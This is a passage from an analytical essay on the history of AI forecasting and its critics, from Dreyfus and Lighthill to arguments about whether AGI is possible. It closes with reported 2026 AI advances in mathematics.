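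People can also tell what is essential in a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program planned a proof by ignoring minor details, but they had first sorted its twelve logical operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus objected that they had done the part that needed insight before the programming began.

Dreyfus called the remaining ability "ambiguity tolerance" and took his main example from Bar-Hillel. In it, a child finds the toy box he has been looking for, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that this means a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A program would need to know that fact and countless others like it. Bar-Hillel concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether".

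Dreyfus then argued that the limits were permanent, because a digital computer can use only facts that someone has made explicit. If it were betting on a horse race, almost anything might matter, including whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just fought with the owner. A program that checked every possibility would never finish, and one that skipped some would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Language posed a similar problem. The meaning of a word depends on its context, and the context depends on the meanings of the words, so a program that must settle one before the other cannot settle either.

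He conceded more than his reputation suggests, accepting that the brain obeys the laws of physics and that a digital computer could therefore simulate it in principle. But he argued that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take far too long. For the near future, he recommended that people and computers work together. In chess, for instance, the player would choose where to look and the machine would count out the moves.

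Dreyfus gave no dates, but he sorted intelligent activities by how far digital computers could get with them, so his report is a forecast as well as a critique.

| Kind of activity | Dreyfus's examples | His forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association without meaning | Nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Programmable | Already done in 1965 |
| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, reading a typed page | Further progress | Correct |
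| Complex formal | Chess, go, complex patterns in noise | Small progress only | Programs beat champions at chess in 1997 and at go in 2016 |
| Nonformal | Riddles, translation in context, varied and distorted patterns | Out of reach | Programs that learn from data now do all of these |

### Papert's reply and the chess game

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote a long reply to Dreyfus that he never finished, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). In it, he accused Dreyfus of almost always getting his facts wrong. The tone is furious, but several of the points are good.

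Papert noted that a human gambler would also miss the horse's allergy. Dreyfus was comparing machines with a person who never overlooks anything, which Papert called the "superhuman human fallacy". He answered the argument about circles with a pair of equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither unknown can be found before the other, yet anyone who knows algebra can work out that x is 100 and y is 1. Programs also routinely handled definitions that referred to themselves.

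Papert also caught Dreyfus in a plain error. Dreyfus had said that checkers programs succeeded because one can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert put the average number of legal moves in checkers at about seven. Looking twenty moves ahead would therefore mean examining 7²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, sequences, which would take a computer some 2,500 years at one sequence per microsecond.

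Papert thought the charge of stagnation rested on old evidence. Most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from an anthology published in 1963, and Papert was almost sure that the early chess programs were full of bugs. By 1968, customers could choose among several dozen kinds of print reader. Papert wrote that their high cost per word compared with human transcribers had held them back. If those machines count, the five-year estimate made in 1959 was wrong by only a few years.

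Papert's best objection was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade. The failures might show that some tasks were too hard for the computers of the day, but Papert asked whether those tasks would also be too hard for a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity.

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with a single comment, taken from Dreyfus's own report: "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. He was right about that sentence, but he had also written that programs were near the limit of what they could do, and had listed chess among the activities in which computers would make little progress.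 His loss to a program two years later was evidence against that claim. Simon's chess forecast still failed when its deadline passed that November.

### How far Dreyfus was right

Muehlhauser expected to side with the AI researchers, since he doubted that a philosopher with Dreyfus's background would have much to tell them. But after reading the report, he found its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and thought that the few AI researchers who replied had often misrepresented it. He guesses that it would have persuaded him at the time, although he admits he can't read it without knowing what happened over the next fifty years. He didn't argue for this verdict in detail.

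*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) also judged Dreyfus right on many points and too sweeping on others. When Armstrong posted the paper on a forum, a reader objected that it included Dreyfus because he turned out to be partly right, and that such a sample would favor outsiders who were right and experts who were wrong. Someone replied that the paper also covers the Dartmouth proposal, which was famous and very wrong, but this hardly answers the objection, because the Dartmouth group were experts. Dreyfus's example shows that an outsider could see the trouble coming in 1965, but it doesn't show that outsiders in general were better judges, and some, such as Taube, were not.

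Dreyfus's critique holds up well as an account of symbolic AI, because people were unable to write down enough rules and facts for a program to cope with ordinary language. But Dreyfus also wrote that significant progress must await computers "of an entirely different sort", and in the long run he looked to "non-digital automata", yet the programs that now translate and recognize faces run on digital computers. Muehlhauser thinks that Dreyfus meant to criticize only symbolic AI, and that "digital computer" in the report is loose wording for one programmed by symbolic methods, but that reading is too generous given what Dreyfus wrote about other kinds of computers.

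Dreyfus also considered whether machines could learn. He quoted Bar-Hillel's view that good translation would require machines that could learn, and he agreed that they would have to learn about the world. But the only successful language-learning program he knew of had memorized pairs of nonsense syllables. He argued that learning a language already requires the human abilities that machines lacked, so "an appeal to learning cannot be used to bypass the problems". He was wrong about this. Today's language models learn from huge amounts of text, and they interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly without anyone giving them a list of facts about boxes and pens.

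Hubert Dreyfus came close to describing what would eventually work. His report quotes Shannon's idea of a computer that would deal in "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", in which no single component had a simple, easily described function. This sounds much like a neural network, a system of many simple connected units that adjusts the strength of its connections as it learns. Shannon thought such a system might need a new type of computer, but a new type of program was enough. In a later essay, Dreyfus and his brother contrasted a school of AI built on logic and problem solving with one built on statistics and learning.

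Papert also misjudged which method would succeed. He dismissed as romantics the people who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organizing machines, and he placed them at the opposite extreme from Dreyfus. In 1969 he and Minsky published a book that proved limits on what simple neural networks could do. Research funding for neural networks soon fell to almost nothing, according to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Muehlhauser quotes.

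Dreyfus's report gave readers in 1965 good reason to doubt that machines would do all human work by 1980, but it did not help them judge whether machines would do so by 2000, by 2030 or never.

### The 1966 report on machine translation

The year after Dreyfus's report, an advisory committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed machine translation. According to Muehlhauser, the committee found that nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine and that no such translation was "in immediate prospect". The US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects.

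The committee reached much the same conclusion as Bar-Hillel, but he had ruled out good automatic translation forever, while the committee spoke only of the immediate future. The committee was right, but its finding would have held even if good translation had arrived fifteen years later, so it is weak evidence about the long run. It was still enough for deciding what to fund that year. Bar-Hillel's explanation of why translation was hard was excellent, but it led him to a false forecast because he assumed that people would have to supply the missing knowledge fact by fact.

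### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI grants. Researchers at Edinburgh were also pressing for an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked for an independent view from James Lighthill, a Cambridge professor of applied mathematics famous for his work on fluid dynamics.

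Lighthill spent two months reading the literature and consulting researchers, including Good, McCarthy and Minsky. He called his report a "highly personal view" by a lay person, meant to supplement the council's specialist reports. He dated it July 1972, and the council published it the following year, with comments by other scientists, as *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

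Lighthill's independence is open to question. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), an article by a Royal Society archivist, cites research by Jon Agar showing that the council gave Lighthill quite a strong steer about what it expected him to find. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy complained that Lighthill referred to many authors but to no specific papers, which makes it hard to trace his judgments to evidence.

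Lighthill divided AI research into three categories by aim. Category A was advanced automation, in which machines replace people for specific purposes, such as reading printed characters, recognizing speech or proving theorems. Category C was the use of computers to study the central nervous system, for instance by modeling part of the visual cortex and comparing the model with experiments. Category B, the "bridge" between the two, consisted mainly of building robots, by which he meant devices that mimic human abilities without replacing people in any useful work.

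Lighthill thought that A and C had clear aims and had made "rather respectable" progress, though less than people had hoped. Machines were getting good at reading print, but speech recognition and translation had been very disappointing. Category B had disappointed even more, and he found it hard to see what it was for. A had more in common with engineering, and C with biology, than either had with the other, so if B wasn't worth doing, there was no reason to treat AI as a single field. Lighthill wondered whether people built robots partly because the idea had captivated the public since the Middle Ages, and he mentioned a theory that men do creative work to make up for being unable to give birth.

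Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion, meaning that the number of possibilities multiplies with every step a program looks ahead. Papert put the average number of legal moves in chess at about 30. Looking six moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, gives 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. Eight moves ahead gives about 656 billion, so a computer a thousand times as fast could look only about two moves further. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he concluded that general methods quickly became too slow, so each problem needed its own detailed rules of thumb.

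The arithmetic still holds, but chess programs got around it by using faster machines and concentrating on promising moves. Later programs learned from practice which moves were promising. Lighthill assumed that people would have to supply that knowledge for each problem. He knew that researchers wanted programs to learn, but thought efficient ways of learning remained "somewhat elusive".

Lighthill also predicted that within 25 years, or by about 1997, category A would simply be applied engineering, category C would have merged with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would have given up on category B. Much of category A, such as machines that read print, did become ordinary engineering. But researchers never gave up on category B, and AI did not break up into separate fields. A single language model can now translate, prove theorems and spot analogies, which Lighthill had listed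 as separate goals of automation.

British AI researchers disagreed about Lighthill's report. Donald Michie, who directed AI research at Edinburgh, defended the work there and asked for more money for computers. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked in the same department, sided with Lighthill. He valued AI as a tool for understanding the brain, and coined the term "cognitive science" in his reply. Neither man was neutral, because their department was so divided that the university had considered splitting it. In June 1973 the BBC televised a debate at the Royal Institution in London in which Lighthill faced Michie, McCarthy and Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had helped set up AI research at Edinburgh.

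According to Bushell, funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. Muehlhauser quotes a history saying that the government ended support at all but two universities. An overview published with the online copy of the report gives a milder account, in which research continued but the loss of confidence lasted almost a decade. In 1982 a review meeting led to a new national effort as part of the Alvey Programme.

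In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency cut its AI funding around 1973, and a law required it to favor research tied to its mission over basic research. But in a history of the field, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson calls the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes", because government and industry paid for promising applications.

Funding cuts make it harder to judge whether the reviewers' pessimism was justified. If British robotics or American machine translation made little progress in the years after a critical report, the reviewers may have been right that the problems were hard, or the researchers may have lacked the money to prove them wrong.

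### Warnings from inside the field

By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had realized how hard it would be to build human-level machines, according to the histories Muehlhauser read. The computer scientist Danny Hillis remembered that MIT's AI laboratory was growing explosively when he visited as a freshman in 1974. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, because methods that worked in simple demonstrations didn't seem to work on larger problems. Dreyfus had described the same pattern in 1965.

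In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that the field had always been on the border of respectability, and therefore "on the border of crackpottery". Patrick Winston of MIT gave one reason in the 1982 *Fortune* article, saying that researchers had found themselves locked into "ever-increasing exaggeration" when money for AI was hard to get. If he was right, some of the early forecasts were made to win grants and are poor evidence of what researchers privately expected.

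Winston was speaking at the start of a new boom in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow area. Minsky had expected in 1967 that AI would be substantially solved within a generation, but he was skeptical of this boom. In 1984, he and Roger Schank argued that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques that had become practical only because computers were cheaper.

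The same year, McDermott chaired a panel of senior AI researchers on whether expectations had again risen too high. He described deep unease among colleagues who had been in the field for more than about four years. They feared that the excitement would end in disaster, which he called an "AI Winter", and he urged them to prevent it "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public". The panel was worried about the market for narrow commercial products, which did collapse a few years later, and not about when human-level machines would arrive.

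## Arguments that try to settle the question by reasoning alone

Dreyfus, Lighthill and the other early critics argued mostly from how research was going. Other writers have tried to show by reasoning alone that AGI must be possible, or that it can't be. If one of the impossibility arguments worked, every dated forecast of AGI would be wrong, and there would be no need to study the track record. We can't test these arguments just by waiting, but most of them depend on an easily missed premise about the world, and a reader who finds it can usually derive a claim that observation could test.

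### Universal computation

The main argument for possibility starts from the fact that one computer can imitate another. In 1936 Turing described a machine that could carry out any step-by-step procedure if someone gave it a description of the procedure. Ordinary computers can do the same, within the limits of their memory. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The human brain is a physical object, and people's intellectual work results from physical processes in it.
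2. A general-purpose computer can simulate any physical process as accurately as anyone likes, given enough time and memory.
3. So some program would respond to every situation as a human brain does.
4. A computer running that program could do the intellectual work that a person can.
5. So AGI is possible.

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, made this argument forcefully in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) posted in abridged form. He wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He argued that "despite this long record of failure, AGI must be possible", because the second premise follows from the laws of physics.

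Deutsch says he proved this universality in the 1980s, according to *Why no AGI?* (2015), a Conscious Entities blog post about his essay. His 1985 paper described a universal quantum computer, which could simulate any finite system that obeys quantum theory. The post also suggests a simpler argument for the same conclusion: if the brain does it, it seems natural that a machine could. This leaves open what kind of machine would be needed, whereas on Deutsch's argument a computer with the right program is enough.

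The weak point is the phrase "any physical process", which covers only physics as we know it. If neurons used some process that no computer can simulate, the second premise would be false. Deutsch mentions suggestions that the brain relies on unknown physics beyond quantum theory, and says that he and most researchers in his field find them implausible. Ordinary quantum effects in the brain would be less of a problem, because a quantum computer could simulate them. A conventional computer could too, but it might need an impractical amount of time and memory. Describing 300 interacting particles with two states each can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

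The claim to test is therefore that everything the brain does can be computed. One well-established exception would refute it, and nobody has found one.

### Shannon's two provisos

Claude Shannon had made the same argument half a century earlier, at the 1961 panel where he said computers were bad at judgment and insight. In a passage Muehlhauser quotes, Shannon said that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory "can, in principle, exactly imitate the human brain". But he attached two caveats, which he called "strings on this result".

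One was time, since a machine that imitates another has to work through a description of it and so usually runs much more slowly. If a simulated brain ran a million times slower than a real one, a second of thought would take more than 11 days and an hour's conversation about 114 years. Such a machine would satisfy all five steps of the argument but be too slow to be useful.

Shannon thought the other proviso mattered more. A computer can imitate a machine only if someone can describe that machine exactly and in full, and nobody could do that for the brain. People didn't know its circuitry in detail, or even how its individual components worked. In 1963 he added that if engineers had ten billion circuit elements, his figure for the number of neurons, they still wouldn't know how to connect them. (The number of neurons is now put at about 86 billion.)

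Universality guarantees that a suitable program exists, but it doesn't help anyone find it. Similarly, every short proof exists among the possible strings of symbols, but mathematicians still have to look for it.

The need for an exact description turned out to be less of an obstacle than it seemed in 1961. Copying a brain requires one, but a machine can do some of what a brain does without being a copy. Developers who train a neural network choose its general structure and a measure of success, but they never describe the finished program.

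In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch also argues that human brains can think anything an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory that technology could remove. The interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast asked him whether a "village idiot" could have created the theory of quantum computing, and pointed out that 21–24% of Americans in a national survey were at the lowest level of literacy, where people can't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. This suggests that two brains can both be universal in principle and still differ enormously in what they ever manage to do, and the same could be true of two programs. Such differences don't refute the mathematics of universality, which concerns what is possible in principle.

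### The argument from evolution

One argument holds that because evolution produced human intelligence without planning, engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and probably much faster. I. J. Good's 1962 plan to start with a machine as intelligent as a small lizard rested on a version of this argument. Muehlhauser quotes Good's remark that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only a million "were spent in human form". From this, Good inferred that building the lizard-level machine would be the hard part.

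Good's inference has fit the record badly. The time an ability took to evolve is a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer. Computers were proving theorems in the 1950s, and one beat the world chess champion in 1997, long before any robot could get around a rough hillside as well as a lizard.

Deutsch makes a similar inference from DNA. He writes that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the information needed for this must lie in the relatively few genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees. He concludes that only a single idea might be missing, though it would be "one of the best ideas ever". But those genetic differences act on a brain that can already see, remember and learn. An engineer starting from nothing would also have to build the abilities that humans and chimpanzees share, so the engineering task could be large even though the genetic difference is small.

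In their 2012 paper *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?*, the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom set out a more basic objection to using evolution as evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce. Intelligent life could evolve on one suitable planet in ten in one universe, and on one in a hundred billion billion in another. In both, everyone who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did evolve. This selection effect would badly mislead people in the second universe if they concluded from their own existence that intelligence is easy to evolve.

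Shulman and Bostrom offer a partial answer. Octopuses and crows evolved clever problem-solving on branches of the tree of life separate from ours, and humans could have existed even if they hadn't. So evolution can probably reach that level without extraordinary luck. But this evidence doesn't extend to human intelligence. Deutsch calls our ancestors' evolution "the only known case of thought starting up anywhere in the universe". One case is enough to show that thought can arise, even given the selection effect, but we can infer very little from it about how much work that takes.

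### Newell and Simon's hypothesis

In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon went beyond the claim that some program would work and proposed that a particular kind of machine, a physical symbol system, has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system stores symbols, combines them into larger expressions and uses rules to create, change or delete those expressions.

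"Sufficient" meant that any large enough symbol system could be organized to act intelligently across the range of situations that people handle. "Necessary" meant that anything with general intelligence, including a person, would turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. They presented this as an empirical hypothesis, comparable to the germ theory of disease. Their evidence was the programs researchers had built and the similarity between how some of those programs worked and how people solve puzzles.

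The sufficiency claim is hard to refute, because when a program falls short, defenders of the claim can always reply that it was too small or badly organized. A single generally intelligent machine that was not a symbol system would be enough to disprove the necessity claim.

Whether today's neural networks are evidence against the hypothesis depends on what counts as a symbol. If the binary digits in any computer count, then a language model is a symbol system, and the hypothesis adds little to the argument from universality. If a symbol has to stand for something, as "rook" does in a chess program with hand-written rules, then the hypothesis makes a real prediction, and the wide abilities of trained networks count against it. A defender could answer that networks form something like symbols during training. Newell and Simon's own research program followed the stricter reading, and the evidence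 since 1975 has mostly been against the hypothesis on that reading.

### AIXI

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wrote down an equation for an ideally intelligent agent, which he called AIXI. At each step, the agent takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a numerical reward *r*. It aims to collect as much reward as possible by the final step, *m*.

The agent doesn't know how its surroundings work, so it considers every computer program that might be producing what it observes. It rejects those that don't fit its experience so far and gives shorter programs more weight than longer ones. Then it takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose well at every later step. In symbols, the action at step *k* is:

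aₖ = arg max over aₖ of Σ(oₖrₖ) … max over aₘ of Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program *q* that produces the given observations and rewards when run on a universal computer *U* with the agent's actions as input. Each program has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a twenty-bit program about one in a million. The square brackets hold the total future reward. Each "max" picks the agent's best action, and each Σ over *o* and *r* adds up what might happen next, using the weights.

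No computer can carry this out. To find the programs that fit its experience, the agent would have to know which ones will eventually produce the right output and which will run forever without producing it. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs up to *l* bits long with a running time of up to *t*. It needs roughly *t* × 2ˡ computing steps for each action. If *l* is 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹.

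AIXI gives "general intelligence" an exact meaning without referring to people. But nobody can build AIXI, so it doesn't show that AGI can be built. The definition also assumes that intelligence means maximizing an external reward, which Deutsch rejects. AIXI also depends on the choice of universal computer, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice can make it behave very badly, for example by never exploring.

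An observer could still test whether practical approximations to AIXI become more general as computers improve. Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built one that learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a reduced version of Pac-Man without being told the rules. It succeeded on a small scale, but the systems that later showed much broader abilities were neural networks trained on huge amounts of text.

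### Why possibility gives no date

A forecast combines the probability that AGI is possible with the probability that it arrives by a certain year if it is possible:

P(AGI by 2050) = P(possible) × P(AGI by 2050, if possible)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI is possible and, if it is, a 20% chance that it arrives by 2050. Their forecast for 2050 is then 10%. If Deutsch convinces them that AGI is certainly possible, their forecast rises to 20%, the highest it can go on that basis. Someone who was already 95% sure that AGI is possible would move only from 19% to 20%. Two people who fully accept the argument from universality can still expect AGI three centuries apart.

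Deutsch separated the question of whether AGI is possible from the question of when it will arrive. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarizes a talk in which Deutsch called AGI "inevitable but very hard" and saw no sign that it was imminent. Many others were less careful, and arguments that AGI is possible helped sustain hopes of its early arrival after particular forecasts had failed.

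An impossibility argument could have a much larger effect on a forecast, because if it succeeded, the first factor and every later probability would be zero.

### Gödel's theorem

In 1961, the year of Taube's book, the Oxford philosopher John Lucas published a more careful argument from Gödel's theorem, which the physicist Roger Penrose developed in books in 1989 and 1994. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that if a consistent system of axioms and rules covers basic arithmetic, and a machine could list its axioms, then the system can't prove every truth of arithmetic. He showed how to construct, for any such system, a statement G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it would contradict itself. So if the system is consistent, it can't prove G, and G is true.

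Lucas argued that any machine's reasoning corresponds to a system of this kind, and that a person can see that the machine's G is true although the machine can't prove it. He concluded that no machine is equal to a human mind. Penrose concluded that the brain must use physics that no computer can simulate, which would make the second premise of the universality argument false.

The argument goes wrong where the person "sees" that G is true. Gödel's proof shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and a system of ordinary strength can prove that conditional statement too. The person has an advantage only if they know the system is consistent, and nobody could be expected to know this about a program complicated enough to match a mathematician. It also isn't clear that human reasoning is consistent. Turing made a related reply in 1950, pointing out that people often give wrong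 answers too. Muehlhauser complains that Taube never dealt with an even simpler reply, which is that if a brain can be intelligent without violating Gödel's theorem, it's hard to see why a machine couldn't.

Testing Lucas's claim requires a mathematical statement that people can settle and a given machine never could, and no one has produced one so far. Penrose's version needs evidence of uncomputable physics in the brain, which no one has found yet either.

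Machines have become very good at the work the argument was about. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude for about six weeks and proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof, released on November 20, 2026, has roughly 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It doesn't refute Lucas, whose argument needed only one statement that each machine couldn't prove. But it would now be odd to cite Gödel as a reason to expect machines to remain worse than people at mathematics.

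### "No free lunch"

Some critics argue that the "no free lunch" theorems make a general-purpose learning machine impossible. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists one such theorem for learning from labeled examples and another for optimization, alongside results about undecidability and incompleteness. According to the learning theorem, every method does equally well on unseen cases when its performance is averaged over all possible rules for labeling them.

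For example, suppose objects have three yes-or-no features, which makes eight kinds of object, and a rule labels each kind either 0 or 1. There are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. A learner sees the correct labels for seven kinds and has to guess the eighth. Exactly two rules fit those seven labels, and they give opposite answers for the eighth. If all the rules are equally likely, any guess has a 50% chance of being right, whatever method the learner uses.

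The important condition is "if all the rules are equally likely". In a world like that, experience would be no guide to anything, and people couldn't learn either. The actual world has regularities that a learner can exploit. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) gives the example of convolutional networks, whose design suits natural images. A learner's built-in leaning toward some patterns over others is called its inductive bias.

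So the theorems rule out a machine that learns best in every conceivable world, which no definition of AGI requires. They count against AGI only if the tasks people do have too little in common for one method to learn most of them. That claim is testable, and language models are evidence against it, because much the same training method has produced systems that translate, write software and prove theorems.

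### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes back other characters. The rulebook makes his answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Since the man does everything a computer would do, Searle concluded that running a program can't by itself produce understanding.

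Critics usually reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and still understand nothing. His critics think this answer assumes, when it needs to prove, that there is no understanding if the man isn't aware of any.

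Philosophers still disagree about Searle's Chinese room argument, but if AGI means doing the intellectual work that people can do, a forecast of it doesn't depend on who is right. The thought experiment assumes that the room answers as well as a person would, so it doesn't rule out any behavior. Searle accepted that a computer might simulate thinking very well. He also accepted that brains are machines, and that an artificial machine might think if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

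Another of Searle's arguments bears more directly on possibility. According to Deutsch's essay on the Oxford Martin School site, Searle noted that people once compared the mind to steam engines and later to telegraph systems, and suspected that the computer was just the latest metaphor. That history is a good reason to be wary of analogies. Deutsch replies that universality is a claim about what a computer can simulate, and that it follows from known physics rather than from an analogy. His argument is stronger, since no one ever had reason to think that a steam engine could simulate every physical process.

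The proof of the Riemann hypothesis prompted a similar dispute. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, so a machine's output that nobody understands isn't one. They have a point about what mathematicians value, but their definition doesn't imply that there is any conjecture machines will fail to settle. Their objection may also be temporary, because Luke Sernau and collaborators have already rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, and VentureBeat reports that readable explanations are starting to appear.

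### A proof of intractability

A more recent argument uses complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much computation different problems require. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues said they had proved that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable in this sense if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer could solve large cases in a practical amount of time.

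Their proof concerns a task they call AI-by-Learning. A learner receives examples of situations and of what people did in them. It must then find a program *A*, no longer than some limit, that behaves as a person might in a new situation *s*. The program passes if

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviors and *Bₛ* is the set of human-like ones in that situation. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviors are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to beat 1% by a margin ε(n). That margin may shrink as the situations grow in size, *n*, but not too quickly. This standard is low, which makes the claim of intractability more striking.

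The proof connects this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone has a source of paired data and knows that either a short program predicts the second item of each pair perfectly from the first, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Finding out which is true is intractable, on standard assumptions. But a fast learner that worked on every source of data would make it easy, because one could give the learner some pairs and check whether the program it found did better than a coin toss. So no fast learner can work on every source.

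Guerzhoy replied that the proof fails because it requires a learner that can handle every source of data. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce their data as a record of human behavior, but their proof covers any data a computer could efficiently generate. Such data could include the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can recover it from the output. Human behavior is much more orderly. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, will reflect the rules of chess. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which researchers have known since the 1980s.

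Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by substituting another task. The proof uses no facts about human behavior, so one could replace "human-like behavior" with "correct labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs, and show by the same steps that learning to label them is intractable. Neural networks have done this successfully since 2012. The same steps would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

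Guerzhoy also considers how to repair the proof. Someone could define human behavior mathematically, which nobody knows how to do, or find some part of it that no machine can learn. For example, people can follow complicated algorithms, and an observer who saw only the inputs and outputs might not be able to predict the results. But people have limited working memory and usually write down intermediate steps, and a learner that saw those steps would have an easier task. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human behavior is learnable, only that this proof leaves the question open, which seems plainly right.

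If the theorem applied to human behavior, fast learners should do no better than chance at producing human-like responses once situations became large enough. Language models do far better than chance on long and varied conversations. Success at a fixed size can't refute an intractability result, which is about what happens as problems grow without limit. But people also deal only with situations of limited size, and a result that held only beyond that size wouldn't stop a machine from matching them.

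Van Rooij and Guest have since restated their position for psychologists. In a press release from Radboud University, they warn that research on AI models "will never be an adequate substitute" for understanding human thought. This claim concerns what psychologists can learn from such models, and it could be correct whether or not AGI arrives.

### Deutsch's prediction and trained systems

Deutsch also made claims about method, which are easier to compare with events. In 2012 he wrote that nobody was better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been, and that the missing piece was philosophical. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people create knowledge by guessing explanations and criticizing them. He thought researchers who expected to turn experiences and rewards into ideas were like doctors trying to cure infections by balancing bodily humors.

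Deutsch argued in his 2019 essay that an AGI has no fixed test of success because it can change its own goals. In a chess game, it might stop trying to win and play the most interesting continuation instead, or invent a new game. He concluded that the technique of setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it "will have to be dropped". He also wrote that every improvement in AI had come from narrowing the range of a program's possible "thoughts", as when chess programs learned to ignore unpromising moves.

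Later evidence has gone against that last claim. Developers trained language models on a very wide range of text, with a testable objective, and the models' abilities became broader. Searching for a proof while the proof checker Lean rejects errors even somewhat resembles guessing and criticism, although someone else sets the problem.

AI's progress in mathematics has also outpaced more cautious observers. In July 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that AI couldn't yet create a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tended to fill gaps with plausible-sounding material. This was a claim about the present rather than a forecast, but it stopped being true within four months. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realized AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind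 of mental work. This is hard to reconcile with the view in Deutsch's talk that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, unless AGI requires something quite different from solving hard problems.

Deutsch thinks it does. He considers choosing which problems to work on to be the essential part, and the evidence on this point is more favorable to his view. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, notes that people gave the machines both the mathematical problems and the history of earlier attempts. VentureBeat similarly observes of the November 2026 results that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

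Some people have adopted this standard late. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a fellow researcher who said, less than a week after the news of the proof, that AI can't be creative because it has never posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. The complaint doesn't apply to Deutsch, who had already written in 2019 that an AGI must choose its own ideas by its own criteria and objectives. But hardly any human has posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis, so requiring one is much too strict a test of human-level ability.

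Deutsch has since accepted a concrete test. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was speaking in Berlin when his host connected Deutsch by video, according to Telecom Live's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*. Altman asked whether Deutsch would be convinced if a future model, GPT-8, worked out quantum gravity, the long-sought theory uniting gravity with quantum physics, and could tell the story of how it did so and why it chose the problem. Deutsch agreed that he would. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

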